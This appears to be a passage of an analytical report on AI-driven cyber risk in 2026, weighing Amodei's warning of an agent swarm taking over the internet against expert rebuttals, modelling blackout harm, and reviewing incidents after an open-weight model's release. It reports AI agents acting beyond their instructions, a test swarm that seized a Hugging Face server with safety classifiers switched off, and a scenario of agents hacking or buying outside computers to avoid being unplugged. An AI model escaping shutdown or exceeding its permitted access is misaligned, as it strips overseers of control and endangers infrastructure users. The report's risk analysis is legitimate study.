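### Amodei's swarm and Lee's reply

AI agents that act outside their instructions could cause a blackout without intending to. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within a year, and perhaps in as little as six months, it might be able to seize control of the whole internet through "a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked machines under common control), according to International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.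 Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

The swarm that prompted this warning had far smaller effects. It ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. Sabin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that OpenAI had also switched off its safety classifiers for the test. Taking over the internet within a year would require an enormous increase in scale.

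Several experts doubt that anyone could take over the whole internet. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told CBS News in *Could AI really take over the internet?* that there is "no central switch to flip", because the internet's millions of routers come from different manufacturers and run different software. AI agents also need a great deal of computing power. An ordinary botnet can run on hijacked cameras and routers, but a large AI model cannot. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute called this dependence on computing power "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A developer can cut off agents that use its hosted model, and an attacker with an open-weight model still has to find and pay for servers.

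Restrictions on an AI tool might fail. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told Gulf News that AI agents could move to outside computers by hacking or paying for them, and that nobody could then unplug them (*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). Agents could also cause great damage without controlling everything. In 2024, a faulty update from one security company disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that a swarm of agents could cause similar disruption on purpose by taking over a few widely used software suppliers.

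The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, takes a view closer to Amodei's. Its staff wrote in its newsletter that AI able to carry out an entire attack on critical infrastructure autonomously could be "a new superweapon", comparable in harm to nuclear weapons and perhaps easier to acquire. By GovAI's analysis, harm on that scale would require successful attacks on many sites at once.

Robert Lee of Dragos thinks the situation is less serious than people like to imagine but worse than most realise. In his view, dramatic scenarios distract from the states and criminals who already use AI to attack hospitals, power plants and water systems. He believes defenders could win but doesn't expect them to.

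The evidence so far favours Lee. People carried out the 2026 attacks on utilities with ordinary methods, and the effects were limited. A botnet of home routers alone would not give anyone control of a circuit breaker, though losing the internet would make it harder for grid operators to coordinate repairs. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests a more direct link, in which hacked thermostats switch on and off together and cause power surges that burn out transformers. Protective relays would probably limit most such attacks to local outages. However, the window for Amodei's prediction runs until September 2027, and autonomous agents have already done things in 2026 that their developers did not expect. His literal prediction seems unlikely to come true, but the argument about routers does not rule out a swarm disrupting a few major suppliers for days, which would still be serious.

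### How readiness changes the harm

Utilities can reduce the harm from an attack even if they can't stop the attacker from trying. A simple measure of an outage is the number of sites that fail, multiplied by the number of people each one serves and the hours they go without service. Deaths don't rise in proportion to this measure, because most hospitals and many vulnerable patients have backup power for a while. The danger rises sharply when it runs out.

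Suppose someone attacks 100 local power utilities that each serve 50,000 people. In the first case, 40 of them fail for 72 hours, and local hospitals have 24 hours of backup power. These numbers are invented, and the table shows cases with different assumptions.

| Preparation | Sites that fail | Hours without power | Total person-hours | Person-hours after backups run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
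| None | 40 | 72 | 144 million | 96 million |
| Controllers off the internet | 10 | 72 | 36 million | 24 million |
| Staff can restore power by hand | 40 | 6 | 12 million | 0 |
| Hospital backups last 72 hours | 40 | 72 | 144 million | 0 |
| Controllers off the internet and manual restoration | 10 | 6 | 3 million | 0 |

Longer-lasting backup power at hospitals covers the most dangerous hours of an outage, but doesn't reduce the outage itself. It also doesn't help people at home who depend on medical devices or heating. Texas counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when blackouts lasted for days, and most died of the cold. The same outage in mild weather would have killed far fewer people.

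Hurricane Maria caused a much longer outage in 2017. It left parts of Puerto Rico without electricity for months, severely disrupted health care and caused an estimated $90 billion of damage, equal to 87% of the territory's annual output, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). The official estimate is 2,975 deaths. The storm also wrecked homes and roads, so an equally long outage caused by a cyberattack would probably do less harm, but many patients would still go without refrigeration, dialysis and working hospitals.

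Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, an equipment maker that sells security services, recommends in POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* that operators routinely save known-safe settings so they can restore them after an attack. Saved settings can also make it safer to reconnect equipment. If engineers can compare a relay's settings with a trusted copy, they do not have to leave a sound transformer switched off while they investigate.

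Someone would also need to direct the response to a large attack. CSIS notes that CISA is the national coordinator but lacks clear authority to give orders to other agencies. It recommends a physical operations centre because digital communications may not work. Utilities that normally arrange repairs by email and mobile phone have the same communications problem on a smaller scale.

Preparation sometimes costs little compared with the possible loss. Centrii estimates that bringing the Texas batteries up to a recognised security standard would cost $800 million to $2.8 billion. If the upgrade fully prevented the $12 billion to $65 billion attack, it would pay for itself as long as the chance of such an attack over the batteries' lifetime was at least 1%, using the lowest cost and highest loss, or 23%, using the highest cost and lowest loss.

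### One large blackout or many small failures

The security vendor Waterfall Security Solutions counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, TechTarget reports. Even if each had been as large as the 2015 Ukrainian attack, and most were probably smaller, attacks at that rate would take more than 200 years to cause as much disruption as GovAI's national blackout.

Most of the economic damage from hacking comes from stolen data, locked files and halted businesses rather than from power cuts. NotPetya alone cost an estimated $10 billion without causing a national blackout. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, claimed that cyberattacks involving AI already cost the world far more than $20 billion a year, the level the survey treated as catastrophic.

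If a $100 billion national blackout has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, its expected cost is $1 billion a year. Two hundred attacks a year on hospitals and utilities, at $5 million each, would cost the same amount. A government that prepared only for the blackout could overlook half of the expected loss.

But two hundred small outages are easier to recover from than one large outage with the same total cost. When one town's waterworks fails, its neighbours can send engineers, spare controllers and bottled water. If the neighbours' waterworks fail too, each town needs its own staff and spares, and the manufacturer can't supply everyone at once. An outage that would last a day in one town could last a week across a region. In another anonymous comment in the expert survey, a respondent predicted large AI attacks that defenders probably could not fully stop but could likely recover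 from if they prepared.

Past blackouts also give little support to predictions of social collapse. Johansmeyer (2025) compared several of them, found no significant civil unrest, and noted that damage from cyberattacks is often reversible. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, argue that AI-enabled cyber operations now rival physical weapons, which would make past blackouts a poor guide. Their claim is most plausible where an attack can destroy equipment that has no spare. A region's recovery may therefore depend more on its stock of spare large transformers than on how quickly it patches its office computers.

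## What happened once comparable models could be downloaded

From 28 August 2026, anyone who could rent large enough servers could run GLM-5.3, a model almost as good as Mythos Preview at writing some exploits. Its release tested several predictions about what would happen if criminals got such a model.

### The predictions

On 9 April, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Zvi wrote that the model would give attackers unknown flaws in "essentially all the software on Earth", and that chaos would result. A day later Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Lambert quotes both remarks as examples of how people talked at the time, though he thinks Zvi's was fairly reasonable. Neither Zvi nor Wiblin specified how much harm would count as chaos or disaster, or how soon it would come, so their predictions are hard to score.

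Lambert had defended open-weight models from the start, but in April he admitted in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open-weight Mythos was a more nuanced case than earlier scares. By early October he was bolder, writing that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's files in April. He expected more hacking, but as an acceleration of the existing trend rather than a sudden jump.

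Critical flaws then came to light so quickly that people began to speak of "Black October". On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He conceded that he had undersold the trouble by saying "fine", at least for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted one. He cared most about whether public infrastructure went down or technology companies just had to work harder. He thought the chaos had so far affected only those who run large digital products.

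The table summarises the main events. AI's role is "shown" if someone has published a specific account of what it did, "claimed" if officials or experts say it played a part without publishing the evidence, and "assumed" if people link the event to AI only because of its timing.

| Event | AI's part | Service lost |
|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws, 21 October | Shown in finding and testing them, assumed in the attacks | Websites that owners took offline to update |
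| Outages, 13–17 November | Claimed for the NSA and the banks, doubtful for Microsoft and the FAA | Email, flights, payments, a classified network |
| Refrigeration attacks, August to November | Assumed | Chilled and frozen storage in hundreds of shops |
| Binance theft, 29 October | Claimed | Withdrawals from the exchange |
| Extortion, January to September | Some use likely, no fully automated attack found | Varies by victim |

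### The October flaws

The security company Wiz estimates that about 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. On 21 October PHP's maintainers released an urgent patch for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a web server without a password.

The flaws arise when PHP runs out of memory while handling a request and jumps straight to its clean-up routine, leaving whatever it was building half finished. Later code treats it as complete, so an attacker who gets the right bytes there can make the server run commands. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) notes that the attacker must know the exact version and build of PHP on the server.

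OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026) reports that Calif, a security start-up, joined an OpenAI programme for finding flaws in open-source software on 30 July. On 1 August its researcher Ryan Austin found several ways to attack PHP. Calif reported one flaw on 11 August and sent a working exploit three days later. Wiz found the same flaw independently on 19 August. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz used both GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Hosted models had therefore helped defenders find the flaw before GLM-5.3's files came out.

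AI seems to have mattered more for exploiting the problem than for noticing it. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying weakness for two years but did not think it was urgent. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, a Wiz researcher said the bug went unfixed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Austin credited human expertise too, and said no model finds every bug with simple prompts.

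The patch came 71 days after Calif's first report. The PHP Foundation, which maintains PHP, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. For the last 54 of those days, attackers could have used GLM-5.3 to search PHP for flaws. Amazon recorded attempts to exploit the flaws about four days before the announcement. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Amazon did not know how the attackers had learned of them. They may have found the flaws with a model of their own, but about a dozen companies worked on the response, so a leak is also possible.

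Once the flaws were public, the internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit them in 45 minutes, and then millions. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed the update. By 24 October the PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack. The following week CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. A researcher also recorded attackers running code on decoy servers he had set up to attract them. Nobody had publicly identified a real victim, but the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly warned that confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months later.

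None of this shows that the attackers used AI, since one person can write an exploit and thousands can run it with an ordinary script. Either way, attackers will have targets for a long time, because 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions.

Lambert counts a critical flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code, as part of the same wave. He doesn't say who found it, so AI's role is an assumption. In November Calif said it had used AI to find a flaw in Java, another very widely used language, and Java's owner Oracle released a patch. In the PHP and Java cases, at least, known defenders found the flaws with AI and the makers fixed them. That fits the defenders-first reply, except for the attempts to exploit the PHP flaw before the patch.

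### Outages and hurried updates

Installing all these patches may itself have caused some of the autumn's most visible disruption. On Friday 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. Microsoft's email, calendars and online meetings also failed that day and were down for more than 24 hours in all. The following Monday, a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments, including some to and from other banks. On Tuesday, an internal NSA network that carries classified messages went down.

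The evidence that security patches caused an outage is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that some systems patched after the PHP alert had not come back up as expected, and that this had happened at the NSA, according to HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*. The agency said only that the network failed during scheduled maintenance. Anne Neuberger, a former senior NSA official, told the Financial Times that she suspected multiple patches were to blame, according to Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*.

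The evidence about the banks is second-hand. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that the office of Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate intelligence committee, linked the bank outages to botched patches for flaws that AI had found. She also cites a newspaper report that bank chief executives had told Congress the same. JPMorgan publicly blamed a "software bug", which may or may not have come from a patch.

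The explanation doesn't fit the other two outages well. Microsoft said a server upgrade had failed and AI was not the cause. The FAA's trouble began when workers replaced copper wire with fibre-optic cable in Arkansas, and the new line sent more data than an older system could handle. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, as saying that nobody had "fully explained anything". Clayton told Congress that the outages were separate and that no state or coordinated attack had caused them.

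Companies are under pressure to patch, whatever caused each outage. Bank of America said in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Mythos had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, told Forlini that teams do not always have time to test every update because attackers can use the published flaws.

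An invented example shows how the threat of attack can make less testing a sensible choice. Suppose a week of testing cuts the chance that a patch causes an outage from 2% to 1%, and a successful attack would cost ten times as much as an outage. The week is worth waiting only if the chance of an attack during it is below

0.01 / 10 = 0.1%.

Many organisations could once assume the risk was that low, but they can't be sure of it now, because GLM-5.3 can turn a published fix into an exploit within days. An open-weight model could therefore contribute to an outage even if nobody attacked with it, by making operators hurry to install patches. However, the flaws that defenders find with restricted models such as Mythos Preview also need patches, so some of this disruption would have come even if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3.

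### Supermarket refrigeration

The refrigeration attacks did the most obvious physical damage. A few US military bases had trouble with their fridges in August. Then, on the night of 11 October, attackers took over cooling controls at about 700 French commercial sites. They raised temperatures from as low as −27°C to more than 50°C, according to LBC's *British supermarkets on high alert as freezers across Europe hit*. Shops lost from tens of thousands of euros to more than €130,000 each. *UK finds fix for fridge and freezer vulnerability after European hacks* (2026) reports that the attacks also caused 15 fires.

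France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denied it. Someone attacked again on 1 and 2 November, in Belgium, Luxembourg, Sweden, Ireland and several other countries. About 40 Delhaize shops had problems, as did 13 SuperValu shops in Ireland. Freedom Bunker's *Britain Quietly Plugs Supermarket Freezer Hole After Hackers Cooked Fridges Across Europe* (2026) reports that three British meat suppliers were also attacked but none lost stock. At a British wholesaler, staff saw a fridge switch to defrost mode and unplugged it.

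There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI, and they may not have needed it. LBC's *UK meat processing firms hit amid fridge and freezer cyber attacks* reports that in France they targeted old internet-connected equipment with default passwords. Security researchers had already found severe flaws in controllers made by Danfoss and Copeland, two of the manufacturers involved, and both had released fixes by August, according to Climate Control News' *firmware issued to secure controllers*. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expects far more cyber incidents in the coming months. He said this was because people could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, not because AI had invented new attacks. His warning was general, and he did not say that this had happened in the refrigeration attacks.

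These attacks count against Lambert's remark that the chaos had stayed with companies that run large digital products, because French shops had been throwing away spoiled food for more than two weeks when he wrote it. He could answer that AI played no part in the attacks, and on the evidence so far he may be right. If he is, the attacks also can't be used as evidence for Wiblin's or Zvi's views.

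Defenders did well once they knew what to look for. The Belgian refrigeration company Sabcobel said the November attack could have been far worse if it had not started patching after the French one, according to The Week's *Supermarket freezer hacks*. In late October a British refrigeration consultancy, Omega Solutions, found a serious weakness in devices used across the country. enikos.gr's *Βρετανία*, which relays a BBC investigation, describes how companies then took thousands of controllers off the public internet, sometimes by sending staff to unplug network cables. One large supermarket chain disconnected hundreds of devices a day for a week. The work took about three weeks, and those involved kept it secret to avoid alerting attackers. Many water utilities had left their controllers exposed despite months of warning. Supermarkets probably did better because they have IT departments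 that can put other work aside.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it within 20 minutes. Binance initially found that someone had used an engineer's compromised laptop to submit unauthorised withdrawals, but later found "additional points of breach". International Business Times' *Binance Hack Explained* reports that the hackers obtained valid signatures from wallets on ten blockchains. The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs concluded that they could probably make Binance's own approval system sign whatever they liked. In that case, they would not have needed to steal the wallets' secret keys.

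*Cyber Heist* quotes an economist, Eswar Prasad, who says AI is "undoubtedly turbocharging" attacks on cryptocurrency. Its most specific evidence is that Chainalysis, another analysis firm, saw thousands of transactions in a short time and thought they suggested automation. But the thieves made those transactions to hide the money after the break-in, and a simple script can send thousands of them. Binance had not published a full account of the break-in, so AI's role in it remains unconfirmed.

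TRM and Chainalysis both attribute the theft to North Korea, though the US government had not confirmed this. North Korean hackers had already stolen $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, more than a year before Mythos Preview. The Binance theft was four times as large and more than twice what thieves took from the whole industry in 2025, according to figures in Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance hit by record USD 6.3 billion hack*. This apparent jump is weak evidence of a trend because it rests on one theft, and the size of a theft depends heavily on how much money the victim keeps in wallets connected to the internet. Lambert also thinks cryptocurrency is a bad indicator of new dangers because it has a long history of hacks.

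Binance suspended withdrawals, which cut customers off from their money. On 30 October it said it expected to restore withdrawals within 48 hours. It promised to cover the losses, and companies that issue or hold digital coins had frozen about $3 billion of the stolen funds. When withdrawals resumed, customers took out $3.6 billion, according to The Week's *Binance hack*.

### Counts of extortion

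Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecommunications group Orange, counts cases in which criminals steal data to sell it or demand a ransom. It recorded about 1,500 cases in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Antena 3, which cites the Financial Times. Some of the 2026 attackers probably used AI tools, but Orange found no automated attack run by AI.

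At the same pace, the full year would bring

7,500 × 12 / 9 = 10,000 cases,

or 41% more than in 2025. That sounds alarming, but Univers Freebox's *« Don’t Go to the Police »* cites an Orange report in which the number of victims had already risen by 44.5% in 2025. On these figures, extortion is growing quickly but no faster than before.

Other counts show much less growth. The security company Bitdefender found 4,641 victims named by ransomware groups in the first half of 2026, 5.9% more than a year earlier, according to Clubic's *Ransomware* (2026). LeMagIT's *Ransomware* (2026) counted 2,085 extortion attempts in the first quarter, against 2,022 in the same quarter of 2025. Bitdefender counts only victims the criminals name publicly, so it misses many who pay quietly.

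These figures are better as a baseline than as a test of GLM-5.3, because both of the lower counts end before its release and Orange's includes only 33 days after it. The figures suggest that Mythos-class hosted models and the weaker open-weight models of early 2026 did not cause a surge in extortion. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, explains this by saying that most criminals use AI to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving away their passwords, and see no point in paying to develop a zero-day when they can get in for free.

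### Limits of a three-month test

By 1 December, GLM-5.3 had been available to download for 95 days. Nobody had publicly tied it to a disaster, or to any of the events above. How much that counts for depends on how often one expected disasters to happen. If they occur at random, at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in 95 days is

e<sup>−95*r*/365</sup>.

If disasters happened once a year on average, the chance of three months without one would be 77%. If they happened once a month, it would be only about 4%. Three months without a disaster are therefore good evidence against monthly disasters but almost none against yearly ones. Even this overstates the evidence, because criminals need time to set up a new model and learn to use it.

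The comparison with EternalBlue gives less support to those who expected rapid disaster. WannaCry struck about four weeks after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and GLM-5.3 had been out for more than three times as long. However, EternalBlue was a ready-made exploit that worked on a vast number of machines. A model first has to find a flaw and build an exploit, and somebody still has to plan the attack.

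A well-hidden intrusion would not appear in any of these counts. Hutchins suspects that China, Russia and the United States are stockpiling their best zero-days for later. "We don't really see what they have, only what they use," he said (translated from Antena 3's Romanian). A state that used an open-weight model to get into a power company in September might reveal nothing until a crisis. The quiet is therefore better evidence about criminals, who usually want to be paid soon, than about states.

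The events can't be neatly divided into those GLM-5.3 caused and those it didn't. Defenders were using similar or better models throughout, so the visible harm was only what they did not prevent. If Calif had not found the PHP flaws in August, an attacker might have found them in October with no patch ready.

Lambert's claim is even harder to test because it concerns April. An open-weight Mythos released then could have been used against Firefox before Mozilla's 271 fixes and against PHP before anyone had shown how to exploit it. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, Glasswing's first partners had had nearly five months to prepare. We would expect a quiet autumn if Lambert was right that the danger was exaggerated, but also if the restriction worked.

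The backlog of unfixed flaws is slight evidence for Lambert's view. In early November, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known fix, and most PHP installations were out of date. Attackers had many open flaws and a capable model, yet no disaster followed, so something else must have held them back, perhaps a lack of skill or motive, or the ease of phishing. But Glasswing concentrated on the software that most people depend on, where an unfixed flaw would have done the most damage, so the size of the remaining backlog is a poor measure of what the restriction prevented.

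Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a more specific disaster than Wiblin or Zvi did. Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești* reports that his reasonable worst case is a "turbo" version of WannaCry or NotPetya, partly driven by AI, that accidentally gets out of control. Ambulances would be turned away and shops would be unable to take payments. Nothing like that had happened by December, but GLM-5.3 was still poor at running a whole intrusion by itself, and an attack that spreads without human direction would need that skill or a very good exploit. A stronger open-weight model would be a better test of his scenario.
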